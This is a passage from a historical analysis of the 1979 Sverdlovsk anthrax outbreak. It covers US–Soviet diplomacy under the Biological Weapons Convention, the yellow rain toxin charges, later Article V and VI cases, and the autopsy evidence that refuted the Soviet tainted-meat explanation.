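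One official told him that infected meat could have killed several people, perhaps even 20, but not hundreds, and that hundreds had died. The real toll was under 70, which was still well above 20, so the argument kept some force but was much weaker than the official believed. Analysts also said they had specific information that the spores had been airborne. They had considered whether burning infected meat could explain this and decided that fire would have destroyed the spores. They pointed out that the Soviets had not claimed to have burned any meat, though guards at the city's checkpoints had burned some.

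Officials were pleased that the Soviets had given a formal answer instead of stonewalling, and thought that specialists might get more out of them. American diplomats would ask to meet senior Soviet biologists and show them some of the intelligence. If Moscow refused, the United States might go to the UN Security Council. If the Soviets vetoed an investigation there, it might ask the General Assembly for censure or sanctions. One official cautioned that Washington would choose its next step only after seeing the Soviet reaction. The United States never lodged an Article VI complaint.

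The administration was also considering asking for scientists from neutral countries to inspect the suspect buildings. Some officials feared that the Soviets would remove the evidence before the inspectors arrived and the United States would "appear silly". The CIA was studying whether the Soviets could clean up the Sverdlovsk plant quickly without outsiders noticing. If they could, the administration would not ask for an inspection.

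This worry was sensible, but it left the Americans in an awkward position. A clean plant would not have proved the Soviets innocent, but most governments would have taken it as proof. The accident was also nearly a year old, so the Soviets had had time to remove evidence. The bodies and hospital records would have been harder to explain away than the plant, but the KGB had confiscated the records.

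American officials also suspected that the Soviets were interested in a World Health Organization inquiry on Soviet terms. Such an inquiry would have suited Moscow's claim that the outbreak was purely a public health matter. Medical inspectors who examined only livestock, meat and hospital care could have declared the outbreak natural without going near Compound 19.

### Soviet articles and a private invitation

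Moscow responded in print. The May 1980 issue of a Soviet journal of microbiology and epidemiology carried a three-page paper on the Sverdlovsk cases by I. S. Bezdenezhnykh and Vladimir Nikiforov, the Moscow specialist who had directed the treatment of victims in the city. The government newspaper *Izvestia* published an article on 15 June, and the popular legal magazine *Man and the Law* published one in September about following veterinary rules.

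Soviet scientists had published studies of earlier anthrax outbreaks, so articles about this one were not unusual in themselves. But they came out more than a year after the outbreak and within months of the American démarche, and they served a diplomatic purpose. Moscow could now cite a scientific paper by a doctor who had been there, without having to let American specialists question him.

Western scientists who read the articles wanted more detail. In a letter to Issraelyan on 30 June, Pugwash (1980), an organization of scientists who meet privately to discuss arms control, proposed a two-day meeting in or near Geneva in August. Its director-general, M. M. Kaplan, a microbiologist and epidemiologist, said he found the May paper and the *Izvestia* article too general. He asked how many people had fallen ill and died, and when. He also asked about their symptoms and autopsy findings, where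 in the city they had lived and worked, what they had eaten, and which vaccines and drugs the doctors had used.

Kaplan suggested six Western participants, including the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, Matthew Meselson, and Philip Brachman, an anthrax specialist at the US Public Health Service who had investigated the 1957 outbreak at the New Hampshire textile mill. He also wanted four or five Soviet scientists who knew the incident thoroughly, preferably from working on it in Sverdlovsk.

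In the 1990s Meselson and colleagues traced the outbreak to Compound 19 mainly by establishing when people had fallen ill and where they had been during the day. Kaplan had asked for much the same information in 1980. Honest answers would have shown that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet doctors did not give Western scientists a detailed account until the later 1980s.

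### The dispute over publicity

On the day Kaplan wrote his letter, an oversight subcommittee of the House Intelligence Committee issued a report on Soviet biological warfare activities. The subcommittee's chairman, Les Aspin, a Democrat from Wisconsin, accused the Soviets of a cover-up. Nine days later he accused the Carter administration, which his own party controlled, of playing politics with the anthrax issue.

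The Soviets had been making that complaint since March. As his American visitor was leaving on 20 March, Komplektov remarked that everything Watson told Korniyenko had appeared in the press within 24 hours, and that this happened "every time". He took the publicity as proof that Washington wanted propaganda rather than an answer.

A more serious version of the complaint is that the Soviet government might have settled the matter privately if the Americans had kept quiet, perhaps by letting specialists talk or by shutting down the work. On this view, accusing the Soviets in front of the other parties to the treaty left them little choice but to deny everything.

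This argument has some merit. The State Department spoke to reporters through an official spokesman, rather than a leak, one day after the démarche and two days before Moscow replied. Once Issraelyan had blamed infected meat at the conference, no Soviet specialist could tell his American counterparts anything else without exposing a public lie.

But the tainted-meat explanation was already eleven months old when Komplektov repeated it, and a government whose military had hidden the truth from Sverdlovsk's own doctors seems unlikely to have told it to an American ambassador. It was protecting a continuing weapons program as well as its reputation. Newspapers in Britain and West Germany had already been printing versions of the allegation for months before 18 March.

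Kaplan's proposal is a partial test of whether the Soviets would have responded to a private approach. He promised Issraelyan a private meeting, with no publicity and no suggestion of government endorsement, and offered it as a way to improve the mood in Washington. The Soviets did not take the opportunity. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because by June they had already publicly committed to the tainted-meat story. A private American approach in the autumn of 1979, when the CIA first heard the rumors, would have been a better test, but the CIA then thought its evidence insufficient.

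A quieter diplomatic approach would probably have brought the same answer from the Soviets, but it might have made them somewhat more willing to discuss that answer with specialists. It would also have spared the administration its confusion over whether the answer was plausible.

### The last exchanges of 1980

The British were also worried, and American and British officials consulted about the case in August. A two-page *Muskie minute to Carter*, listed in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's archive, is titled "UK Demarche to Soviets on Sverdlovsk". London was evidently making, or at least considering, its own approach to the Soviets. Edmund Muskie became Secretary of State in May, so the minute dates from the last eight months of Carter's presidency.

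By then Sverdlovsk was one of many grievances. Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on a chemical weapons ban had already run into difficulty over verification, because the Americans insisted on on-site inspections and the Soviets would not allow them. The State Department's *Preface* to its volume of Carter-era arms control documents lists the anthrax outbreak and allegations of chemical warfare in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia among the things that particularly affected those talks. In the autumn the Americans also accused the Soviets of testing nuclear weapons above the agreed size.

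Muskie met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in New York on 25 September, but they did not get to Sverdlovsk even though the meeting ran over. In *Message From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter* (1980), Muskie reported raising it on 4 October with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, along with Poland, a recent Soviet nuclear test, human rights and a construction problem at the new American embassy in Moscow.

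He gave Dobrynin an unsigned note for Gromyko. The Americans warned in it that the problem would "not simply go away with the passage of time" and again proposed technical discussions among experts. They said they would rather settle the matter between the two governments but would consider other means under the BWC, "including possible multilateral action". They also pointed out that the unresolved question could hurt the chances of ratifying SALT II.

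This last point was more of an appeal than a threat. The Carter administration wanted SALT II too, and Muskie assured Dobrynin in the same note that the United States was still committed to ratifying it. He did not specify any multilateral action, set a date, or name anything the Soviets would lose if they kept refusing.

Dobrynin replied that the two sides had discussed Sverdlovsk "hundreds of times" and that he saw no use in discussing it further. On 27 October he brought Muskie an answer from Gromyko, who complained about the choice of questions and the way the Americans had put them. On the anthrax outbreak, Gromyko said only that the Soviet Union reaffirmed its position. Eight days later Carter lost the presidential election to Ronald Reagan.

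## Why no formal complaint or penalty followed in the 1980s

When Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, Moscow had already told Washington that it saw nothing left to discuss about Sverdlovsk, but his administration kept asking. According to *CBW SIG Issues*, the options paper of 2 October 1981, the United States had made six démarches about the outbreak. It had raised the matter again on 1 October, in a complaint that also covered toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. The Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington dismissed the complaint as a propaganda ploy.

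Officials had already planned for a refusal in a strategy paper, the State Department's *CBW Arms Control* (1981), which circulated within the government on 23 September. They wanted to expose the Soviet programs without endangering intelligence sources, get the Soviets to halt or curtail illegal work, and impose "an appropriate political price". They proposed public criticism at the United Nations, followed by a meeting of BWC parties. If these steps failed, the United States might complain to the Security Council or withdraw from the treaty. The administration never took those last two steps, and neither paper listed economic sanctions as an option.

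| Response | Did Western governments use it? | What stopped or limited it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article V consultation | Partly. Washington asked Moscow for talks from March 1980, but no party called a meeting open to all | Moscow denied that the treaty applied |
| Article VI complaint | No | The expected Soviet veto, and the need to produce evidence |
| UN inquiry | Only into alleged chemical and toxin attacks in Asia | The accused governments kept investigators out |
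| Economic sanctions | Not over Sverdlovsk | Washington saved them for Afghanistan and Poland |
| Withdrawal from the BWC | No | The United States did not want germ weapons back |
| Publishing the evidence | Partly, in official reports and a 1986 booklet | Protection of intelligence sources |
| Rearmament | Yes, in chemical weapons and biological defense | Congress held up money for chemical weapons |

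### The Soviet veto

An Article VI complaint would have gone to the Security Council, which would then have had to vote on whether to investigate. Such a vote needs nine of the Council's fifteen members and no veto from a permanent member, as Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) explains in connection with a later case. The Soviet Union could therefore block an investigation of itself. (The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but permanent members have rarely done so.)

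*CBW SIG Issues* warned that the Soviets "will certainly veto" any action. Bowman (1982), a Congressional Research Service analyst, explained why this discouraged the administration in a briefing paper he updated until September 1983. A veto would embarrass Moscow, but it might also seem to close the matter and leave Washington with fewer options.

The prospect of a Soviet veto was a plausible but not conclusive reason not to complain to the Security Council. In January 1980 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution on its invasion of Afghanistan, and the General Assembly then deplored the invasion by 104 votes to 18. A veto over Sverdlovsk might have led to a similar vote. But many governments doubted that the anthrax had come from a laboratory, whereas nobody doubted that Soviet troops were in Afghanistan.

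In a secret 15-page memorandum from about 1982, which Wampler and Blanton summarize, officials considered what would legally count as a violation and how the United States could bring formal charges before the relevant international bodies. They dealt with Sverdlovsk together with the alleged use of toxins in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia.

There was good evidence that something had happened at Sverdlovsk, but under the BWC's purpose test Washington would still have had to show why the laboratory kept anthrax. Supplying toxins to an ally for use in war would plainly have broken the BWC, as Bowman noted, but it was much less certain that this had happened. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, did not cover an accident inside the Soviet Union. Moscow could also argue that the protocol did not protect Afghanistan or Laos, because neither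 had joined it.

### Why Washington held back

The uncertainty of the evidence best explains why no formal complaint followed. In October 1981 the intelligence agencies' working group called an active weapons program at the Sverdlovsk facility only "possible". To win a vote in the Security Council, the Americans would have had to persuade eight other members to infer an illegal purpose from an unknown quantity of spores. Yet within a few years the administration publicly accused the Soviets of a violation without that reservation. The uncertainty seems to have discouraged the government from putting the charge to a vote, but not from making it.

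A complaint also risked exposing sources, because it had to include all possible evidence. Much of what Washington knew came from informants, some of whom might still have had relatives or contacts in the Soviet Union. The strategy paper aimed to expose the Soviet programs only as far as it could without compromising intelligence sources. In 1980, however, the Carter administration had been willing to show Soviet biologists some of the intelligence, so secrecy did not rule out all disclosure.

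Doubts about the military value of germ weapons probably made the matter less urgent. According to the State Department paper, American negotiators knew in 1972 that they could not adequately verify the BWC. They accepted it partly because the "questionable military utility" of biological weapons seemed to make cheating unlikely and to limit the harm if it happened. By 1981 officials thought they had been too optimistic about cheating, but they did not reassess the harm. They described the Soviet chemical threat as very serious and predicted high NATO casualties from it, but said nothing comparable about germ weapons.

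The common suggestion that Washington kept quiet to protect other arms control talks fits the Carter administration, which still hoped to ratify the SALT II treaty, but not Reagan's first year. Reagan's officials thought a verifiable ban on chemical weapons was a remote prospect, and their first objective was to get new American chemical weapons built. They saw the Soviet record as a way to shift the blame for the stalled talks onto Moscow.

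Washington needed its allies' permission to station new nuclear missiles in Europe, and Bowman reported a worry that they might refuse if they blamed the United States for a breakdown in talks on such missiles. In March 1982 Viktor Issraelyan, the Soviet ambassador who had presented the tainted-meat explanation in Geneva, suggested privately that Moscow might discuss compliance if the two countries resumed talks on chemical weapons. The previous autumn, Washington had considered resuming those talks only if the Soviets agreed to discuss American concerns.

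The argument that Washington had used up its sanctions over Afghanistan works for 1980 but not for later years. Carter had cut grain sales, restricted technology exports and led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics before he asked about anthrax, which left him little with which to threaten the Soviets. But Reagan lifted the grain embargo in April 1981, while Moscow was still refusing to discuss the outbreak, and apparently asked for nothing about Sverdlovsk in return. That December he imposed new sanctions over martial law in Poland, so the government could still find penalties when it cared enough about the offense.

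Congress did not push for penalties over the toxin charges either. On 30 September 1981 the Senate voted 92 to 0 for an amendment by Senator Gordon Humphrey that condemned the use of toxins and chemical agents in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan and urged the President to get an explanation from Moscow.

### What the allies did

Britain, a fellow depositary of the BWC, was the first ally Washington consulted. On 14 August 1980 an American arms control official met a British diplomat in Washington to propose talks about Sverdlovsk, which the two governments might later open to other allies. London accepted within two weeks. Britain may also have approached Moscow directly, but neither it nor any other ally lodged an Article VI complaint, although each had the same right to do so as the United States.

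The allies did more about the alleged toxin attacks in Southeast Asia. In June 1982, Canada sent the UN a report concluding that known local diseases and natural toxins could not explain the accounts. France, Belgium and the Netherlands joined the United States, Sweden and others in a resolution asking the Secretary-General to compile a list of experts and laboratories for future investigations. The General Assembly adopted it that December, and the Secretary-General's present power to investigate alleged chemical and biological attacks developed from it. But the resolution concerned the use of weapons, so it would not have helped with a laboratory accident.

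According to the State Department paper, the allies widely supported American demands for verification. They were less keen on new chemical weapons, and officials expected them to press for a link between those weapons and arms control. They also resisted economic penalties. In 1982, when Reagan extended his sanctions over Poland to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, Western European governments told the companies to continue, and he dropped the measures in November. It is hard to imagine those governments accepting similar losses over the disputed 1979 outbreak.

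### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia had described aircraft dropping yellow powder or drops, which people called yellow rain. They said it caused itching, nausea, bleeding and death. Many of the refugees were Hmong, a people of the Laotian highlands who had often helped the Americans during the Vietnam War.

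No known weapon produced this combination of effects. Analysts guessed that the cause might be mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi. In August 1981 a laboratory found three of them on a leaf and a twig from Cambodia. Bowman lists the evidence that followed: toxins in water and in powder scraped from rocks, signs of toxin in victims' blood, and two contaminated Soviet gas masks from Afghanistan. In February 1982 the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union had developed the toxins and supplied them to Laotian and Vietnamese forces. That month Haig spoke of "scores of thousands" of civilian casualties in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan.

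The administration now had two charges under the same treaty and usually made them together. Its supporters cited the anthrax outbreak as a sign that the Soviets could make toxins for their allies. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency put the toxin charge at the front of its public booklet on Soviet germ warfare, although the booklet was mainly about disease agents.

Skeptics objected that there were few physical samples and that the government had released little information about how they were collected and shipped, so they could have been contaminated. Scientists also knew too little about whether these toxins occurred naturally in the region. Matthew Meselson, who also doubted the American account of Sverdlovsk, noticed that the samples contained a lot of pollen. He suggested that the yellow spots were bee droppings on which fungi had grown. Critics replied that nobody had reported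 such poisonings in the region before, and that one bee could not have gathered so many kinds of pollen.

In December 1982, UN investigators reported that circumstantial evidence supported some of the allegations, but they reached no firm conclusion because Laos and Afghanistan had refused them entry and Cambodian officials would not guarantee their safety. The American delegation complained of "self-defeating standards of evidence".

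In September 1983 Bowman still considered the evidence "very strong" and saw none that disproved the charges. But the lack of contrary evidence was weak support, because investigators could not enter the countries concerned. British government chemists later tested samples and found no toxins. By the end of the decade most scientists who had followed the dispute thought the charge had failed, and Wampler and Blanton call it unsubstantiated.

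The failure of the toxin charge also damaged the case on Sverdlovsk. Wampler and Blanton think it probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about the anthrax charge, because both charges came from the same agencies. He had some reason to generalize, since the agencies had relied heavily on second-hand testimony in both cases and, having misjudged one set of witnesses, might have misjudged the other. But a leaf sample from Cambodia had no bearing on satellite images of decontamination trucks or on the cluster of deaths at the ceramics factory. The administration had tied its stronger charge to its weaker one, and then had trouble getting people to judge them separately.

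### The noncompliance reports

In January 1984 Reagan sent Congress the first in a series of reports on Soviet breaches of arms control agreements. He found that the Soviets had violated the BWC by keeping an offensive program and by helping to produce, transfer and use toxins. Later reports repeated the charge about the program nearly every year. In *Soviet Non-compliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1991), George H. W. Bush told Congress that the Soviet Union had maintained an active offensive program since the 1930s.

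The reports repeated the charge officially and regularly but attached no penalty to it. By contrast, Reagan announced in May 1986 that the United States would stop observing the SALT limits on nuclear weapons, citing Soviet violations as a reason. Washington also refused to sign a treaty on strategic arms until Moscow dealt with a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, whose location broke the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. In 1989 the Soviets agreed to dismantle it. Satellite photographs could establish that violation because they showed the radar's location, but they could not show the purpose of the work inside a microbiology laboratory.

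The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in the foreword to its 1986 booklet that breaches of the BWC were extremely hard to identify because peaceful and military disease research were "virtually indistinguishable". He still concluded that the Soviets had developed and produced biological weapons. The booklet based this conclusion on the size of the Soviet effort, which the agency thought no peaceful purpose could justify. The agency was right about the program, but readers outside the government had to take its estimate of the size on trust.

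### What the charges changed at home

The Pentagon's research budget for defense against diseases such as anthrax grew sixfold during the 1980s, to $90 million a year, according to The Moscow Times. Suspicion of the Soviets was surely part of the reason, though officials also worried about genetic engineering and programs in other countries. The increase was tiny compared with a defense budget of around $300 billion.

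In its strategy paper, the administration judged that the United States was unlikely to restart its germ weapons program "under any circumstances". Withdrawing from the BWC would therefore have freed the country to do something it did not intend to do. It would also have let Moscow present Washington as the government that had abandoned the treaty.

For chemical weapons, by contrast, Reagan certified to Congress in February 1982 that resuming production was "essential to the national interest". The Pentagon asked for $30 million to build binary weapons, which keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until the weapon is on its way to the target. Bowman thought the charges against the Soviet Union might have influenced this plan, though she noted that officials did not formally link the two. Congress withheld the money for several years, and production began only in December 1987.

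At a Moscow press conference on 11 March 1982, recorded in the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1982), Soviet officials portrayed the American allegations as a pretext for making new chemical weapons. Secret American papers from the previous autumn, in which officials put chemical rearmament first among their objectives, partly support the Soviet claim. This is good evidence that the Reagan administration found the charges useful, but it does not show that anyone invented them. American agencies had suspected the Sverdlovsk facility long before Reagan was elected.

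Americans disagreed about what the charges meant for arms control in general. Some thought the Soviets had shown they would break any agreement. Others blamed treaties that had no means of enforcement, and wanted better ones. Richard Burt, who ran the State Department's bureau for political and military affairs, took the second position in November 1981, when he told senators that future agreements would have to contain whatever verification provisions were needed.

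The Soviet Union did not seriously consider on-site inspection until the 1986 Stockholm agreement on military exercises and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, according to *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (2019), a paper from CISSM, a University of Maryland research center. Western negotiators had wanted inspections of nuclear and conventional forces long before Sverdlovsk, so the anthrax dispute probably added only a little to the pressure. The BWC gained no inspection provisions in these years.

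### The 1986 review conference

The parties to the BWC met again in Geneva in September 1986, a year and a half after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. The Chernobyl explosion that April had already forced his government to disclose more about a disaster than it usually did. At the conference, a Soviet health official, Dr. Antonov, gave a briefing on the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which Moscow had until then called an internal matter.

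The parties agreed on confidence-building measures. Each year they would exchange information on laboratories that handled the most dangerous organisms and on unusual outbreaks of disease. They would also encourage scientists to publish their results and visit one another. The measures would have required the Soviet Union to report an outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk, but it would have written the report itself, and nobody would have had the right to check it.

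The parties also agreed that any of them could call a formal consultative meeting to discuss a compliance problem. This closed the gap that had left Washington's Article V requests dependent on Soviet goodwill. Washington did not call such a meeting about Sverdlovsk, though it continued to accuse the Soviets of a violation.

Some American scientists thought the government should change its case instead. The memorandum *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance* (1986), written on 23 October after a National Academy of Sciences committee visited Moscow, accepted the new Soviet account of the epidemic as very likely true. It advised Washington to keep pressing about secret military laboratories but to stop citing the epidemic as important evidence. The distinction was useful because the purpose of the laboratories was the central question. But the government would have been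 wrong to stop citing the epidemic, since it was the only event that had let outsiders see anything of what Compound 19 contained.

### The requests of 1986 to 1989

At the conference a Soviet official mentioned a report on the outbreak, and the American embassy later asked Moscow for it. Early in 1987 the Soviets handed over two and a half pages.

In October 1987 the Soviet Union made its first declaration under the new measures. It listed a military microbiology institute with sites at Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Aralsk, and described the institute's work as biological defense. The United States had been suspicious of the Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk sites since at least 1975, and Aralsk lies near the Aral Sea, where the Defense Intelligence Agency suspected there was a testing site. A year before the declaration, the agency had complained that Moscow had never acknowledged the Sverdlovsk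 facility. The declaration gave the locations of some laboratories, but outsiders still had only the Soviet government's word about their purpose.

In April 1988 three Soviet health officials gave American scientists a much fuller account of the outbreak than the US embassy in Moscow had received, which annoyed Washington. In a July cable, *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (1988), the State Department instructed the embassy to call the outbreak "an important unresolved issue" and to complain that private groups were learning more than the government. The embassy was also to ask for information that others could independently confirm, and for maps showing whether the declared Sverdlovsk site was in or near "Military Cantonment 19", another name for Compound 19.

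An American diplomat delivered the request on 8 July. Because he left an informal paper instead of a diplomatic note, a Soviet official asked whether it was really official, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (1988). The diplomat said it was.

The Soviets answered on 11 August, the embassy reported in *Soviets Provide More Info on Sverdlovsk* (1988). They handed over a 21-page analysis by the doctors who had defended the tainted-meat explanation, and information on the laboratory's location. They said they had no obligation to provide any of this and were doing so for the sake of openness and trust. They in turn complained that the United States had submitted its declaration two months late and had understated the extent of its defense research, and they asked for more information on the laboratories that worked under contract for the Pentagon.

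The American reply took nine months. According to the State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989), an arms control official called in a Soviet diplomat in Washington on 16 May 1989. He asked for further clarification of the Sverdlovsk facility, whose location the Soviets had corrected in December. He also offered an exchange on the laboratories, starting with lists of papers that scientists at the declared sites had published in 1988. Such lists could reveal something about a laboratory, but a secret weapons program would be unlikely to publish its results.

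Over ten years, Washington had gone from demanding an explanation to exchanging bibliographies with Moscow. Soviet answers had become longer and more polite, but they still blamed infected meat, and the Soviets still did not give access to the site. Later in 1989 a defector gave Western governments much better evidence, which they raised privately with Moscow in 1990.

### Later uses of Articles V and VI

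Governments have since tried both of the BWC's formal procedures. Cuba's 1997 case against the United States was the first to use the consultative meeting agreed in 1986. The third review conference had also confirmed in 1991 that such a meeting or any single party could take a complaint to the Security Council (Zanders 2022, *Treaties are like Roses*), but no state did so for another three decades.

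Russia was the first. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, it alleged that the United States was funding a network of biological weapons laboratories there. Part of its case rested on an agreement between Ukraine and the Pentagon about dangerous pathogens, which the Russian Foreign Ministry said obliged Ukraine to send strains to the United States on request. The ministry argued that American requests for especially virulent or drug-resistant strains would open the way to a breach of Article I. But disease laboratories have ordinary reasons to study such strains, and an agreement that might permit a breach is weak evidence that one occurred.

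*Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention* (Quinn, 2022) reports that Russia raised the allegation in the Security Council three times between March and May and requested a consultative meeting on 29 June. Delegations from 89 countries attended. Unlike the Soviet Union in 1980, the accused governments took part and sent technical experts to explain the laboratories' work. An American statement, reprinted in HSToday's *U.S. Refutes Russia’s Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine* (2022), said that more than 35 of the 42 countries that spoke recognized the value of the cooperation. This is one side's count, but UN News (2022) also reported that the meeting ended without consensus.

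In October Russia lodged the first Article VI complaint and asked the Council to set up a commission to investigate. On 2 November only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal fell seven votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, attributes the result to the weakness of Russia's evidence.

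The episode also showed that the parties had not agreed since 1972 on who should investigate an Article VI complaint or how. Russia therefore wrote its own rules into the draft resolution, and other Council members objected. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded that the Article V meeting had done little to resolve the accusations and that the Council vote had left some legal questions open.

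## Testing the tainted-meat explanation

Diplomats argued for a decade over whether Moscow had to explain the outbreak. Doctors and biologists eventually determined its source, but only after some distinguished American scientists had nearly accepted the Soviet explanation that tainted meat was to blame.

### The Soviet account at its strongest

In August 1986, four Soviet physicians who had worked in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak spent three days in Moscow explaining it to Matthew Meselson. They included Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister who had taken charge in 1979, and Vladimir Nikiforov, who had run the special wards. In April 1988, Burgasov, Nikiforov and a colleague gave much the same account to more than 200 specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

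The tainted-meat explanation begins with a shortage of animal feed. The summer of 1978 had been wet, and the authorities decided to let private livestock owners buy bone meal, a supplement made of grain and ground slaughterhouse waste. A plant at Aramil, about 15 kilometers southeast of the city center, produced a 29-ton batch without sterilizing it properly. Workers kept no record of sterilizing times and moved raw and treated material in the same wheelbarrows. The batch went on sale on 25 March 1979, and the first known animal case followed on 29 March. Livestock then caught anthrax in at least eight villages and settlements, and some owners slaughtered sick animals and sold the meat privately.

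The doctors counted 96 human cases. They classed 17 as skin anthrax, in people who had butchered sick animals, and all of those patients survived. They classed the other 79 as intestinal anthrax, and 64 of those patients died. The largest cluster was at a ceramics factory in the south of the city, where about 30% of the patients worked. The doctors' explanation, which Meselson (1986) recorded a week later in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*, was that the factory had received 15 carcasses on 8 April, at least one of them infected, and put the meat on sale.

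They also offered physical evidence. Soviet laboratories had grown anthrax from the bone meal, the meat and the patients, and simple tests suggested it was all one strain. Nikiforov showed color autopsy photographs of severe bleeding in the intestines. He said the inner surface of the lungs had been free of bleeding in every case.

This account was much better than the oral statement of 1980, but parts of it were hard to reconcile. The doctors said that people usually fell ill three to five days after eating infected meat, so the factory's carcasses could hardly have made anyone ill before 11 April. By the doctors' own daily figures, however, 45 of the 96 patients had reached a hospital by the end of 10 April. The explanation therefore holds only if the factory workers fell ill later than many of the other patients, and Meselson recorded no dates for them.

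The bone meal evidence was also ambiguous. The samples that yielded anthrax came from farms where animals had died. If a cloud of spores had passed over those farms, it could have contaminated the feed.

### Why Meselson and others found it plausible

In early 1980, Julian Hoptman, the CIA's main analyst on the outbreak, asked Meselson to come to the agency's headquarters as a consultant. According to the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Correspondence*, Meselson believes he saw everything Hoptman saw, including the reports from informants. One informant, a physician who had been in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and later emigrated to Israel, thought the victims had inhaled the spores, but he had not treated any of them.

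In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Meselson recalled that the timing had impressed him most. New cases had appeared for six weeks, but he, like the intelligence analysts, trusted the textbook view that people fell ill within about a week of exposure. Tainted meat seemed to fit this pattern better than a passing cloud because people could keep it in a refrigerator and eat it weeks later.

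Most steps of the Soviet account also had precedents. The Soviet Union reported 2,607 anthrax outbreaks in livestock between 1971 and 1980. In 1952 a 100-ton lot of imported bone meal infected hundreds of pigs in Ohio and neighboring states. In 1927 infected sausage apparently killed 27 people in the Russian city of Yaroslavl. These cases showed that the Soviet story was possible, but the deadliest killed fewer than half as many people as the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

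Meselson also doubted the American account because Donald Ellis, a Northwestern University physicist who had worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May 1979, had noticed nothing unusual. Ellis's account should have counted for very little, because he had also missed the radio warnings, posters and roadblocks that the Soviet doctors described. His experience was no more consistent with tainted meat than with an airborne release of anthrax.

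Joshua Lederberg, the Nobel laureate, shared Meselson's view. The archive names him as the writer of *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance*, the 1986 memorandum that called the Soviet account very likely true. Lederberg dismissed most of the émigrés' testimony as hearsay from people who did not understand the different forms of anthrax. It was hearsay, but it could still have been true. He also gave the Soviet doctors' evidence too much credit, since outsiders could not check that either.

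Meselson's own view is harder to determine. In January 1988 he told American diplomats that the Soviet explanation was "completely plausible" but that whether it was truthful was another question, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Discussions on 1979 Sverdlovsk "Anthrax" Incident and Current Status of Chemical Weapons* (1988). That September he wrote in an article that further Soviet documents might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence". In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

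Decades later he told Statecraft that he had held "no great belief at the time", and that he should have made clear in the article that he was reporting what the Russians had told him. The article favors the Soviet account more than he remembered.

Meselson consistently argued that somebody had to go to Sverdlovsk. In 1983 a Soviet science official seemed willing to arrange a visit, and John McMahon, a senior CIA official, gave Meselson the laboratory's coordinates so he could tell if his hosts took him to the wrong place. The Soviet official withdrew after the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner.

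### The CIA's objections

The US government remained unconvinced. After Meselson reported on his 1986 talks, State Department officials said he had not pursued the "tough questions". In December 1987 Reagan told Congress that much of the Soviet account was inconsistent with contaminated meat as the cause.

On 12 May 1988, a month after the lecture tour, the CIA completed a nine-page report on what it called a continuing deception. Censors have removed much of the text, but according to Wampler and Blanton, the CIA considered the Soviet explanation of why most of the victims were men a fabrication. The Soviets had claimed that the male head of a household always got the largest portion of meat, and that drinking had given many men ulcers or gastritis, which made them easier to infect.

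The CIA had reason to be suspicious, because the Soviet explanation seems designed to make the tainted-meat theory fit an awkward fact. But the sex of the victims was not strong evidence in itself. Investigators in the 1990s never fully explained the victims' ages either, even though they were sure that the spores had been airborne.

The doctors had told Meselson that no two patients came from the same household, which was a stronger objection to the tainted-meat explanation because families normally share their meat. If 2,000 people ate infected meat, a number within the range the doctors gave, and 79 of them fell ill, the rate of illness was about one in 25. If each patient had shared the meat with two relatives, about six of those relatives should also have fallen ill. People who inhaled spores at different workplaces would rarely be related.

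### What the autopsies showed

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Yeltsin's government allowed foreign scientists into the city, and in June 1992 Meselson arrived with a team for two weeks. The team included the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, the pathologist David Walker and Olga Yampolskaya, a physician who had treated victims in 1979 and had been part of the Soviet side at the 1986 meeting in Moscow.

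Walker and Yampolskaya worked with Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, the local pathologists who had kept tissue from the autopsies. The four examined organs and tissue samples from 42 victims and published their findings in March 1993. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reports that they found bleeding in the chest lymph nodes of all 42 victims, but in the abdominal lymph nodes of only nine. The nodes nearest to where the bacteria enter should be damaged early, so this pattern pointed strongly to the lungs as the route of infection.

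Of the 42 victims, 39 also had intestinal damage, so the damage in Nikiforov's photographs was real and typical. The pathologists argued that most or all of this damage came late, when the blood carried bacteria from the chest to the rest of the body. Nikiforov's remark about the lungs could also have been true, since inhaled spores do much of their harm in the lymph nodes between the lungs. But he had told his American audiences that the nodes draining the intestines were badly damaged, and the pathologists found bleeding in those nodes in fewer than a quarter of the victims. His audiences had no photographs of the chest nodes for comparison.

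The pathologists admitted that they had no direct comparison for their findings, because nobody had published a study of the organs of people known to have died from eating anthrax. Even so, it is hard to see how infected meat could have damaged the chest nodes of all 42 people and spared the abdominal nodes of 33.

### Where the victims had been

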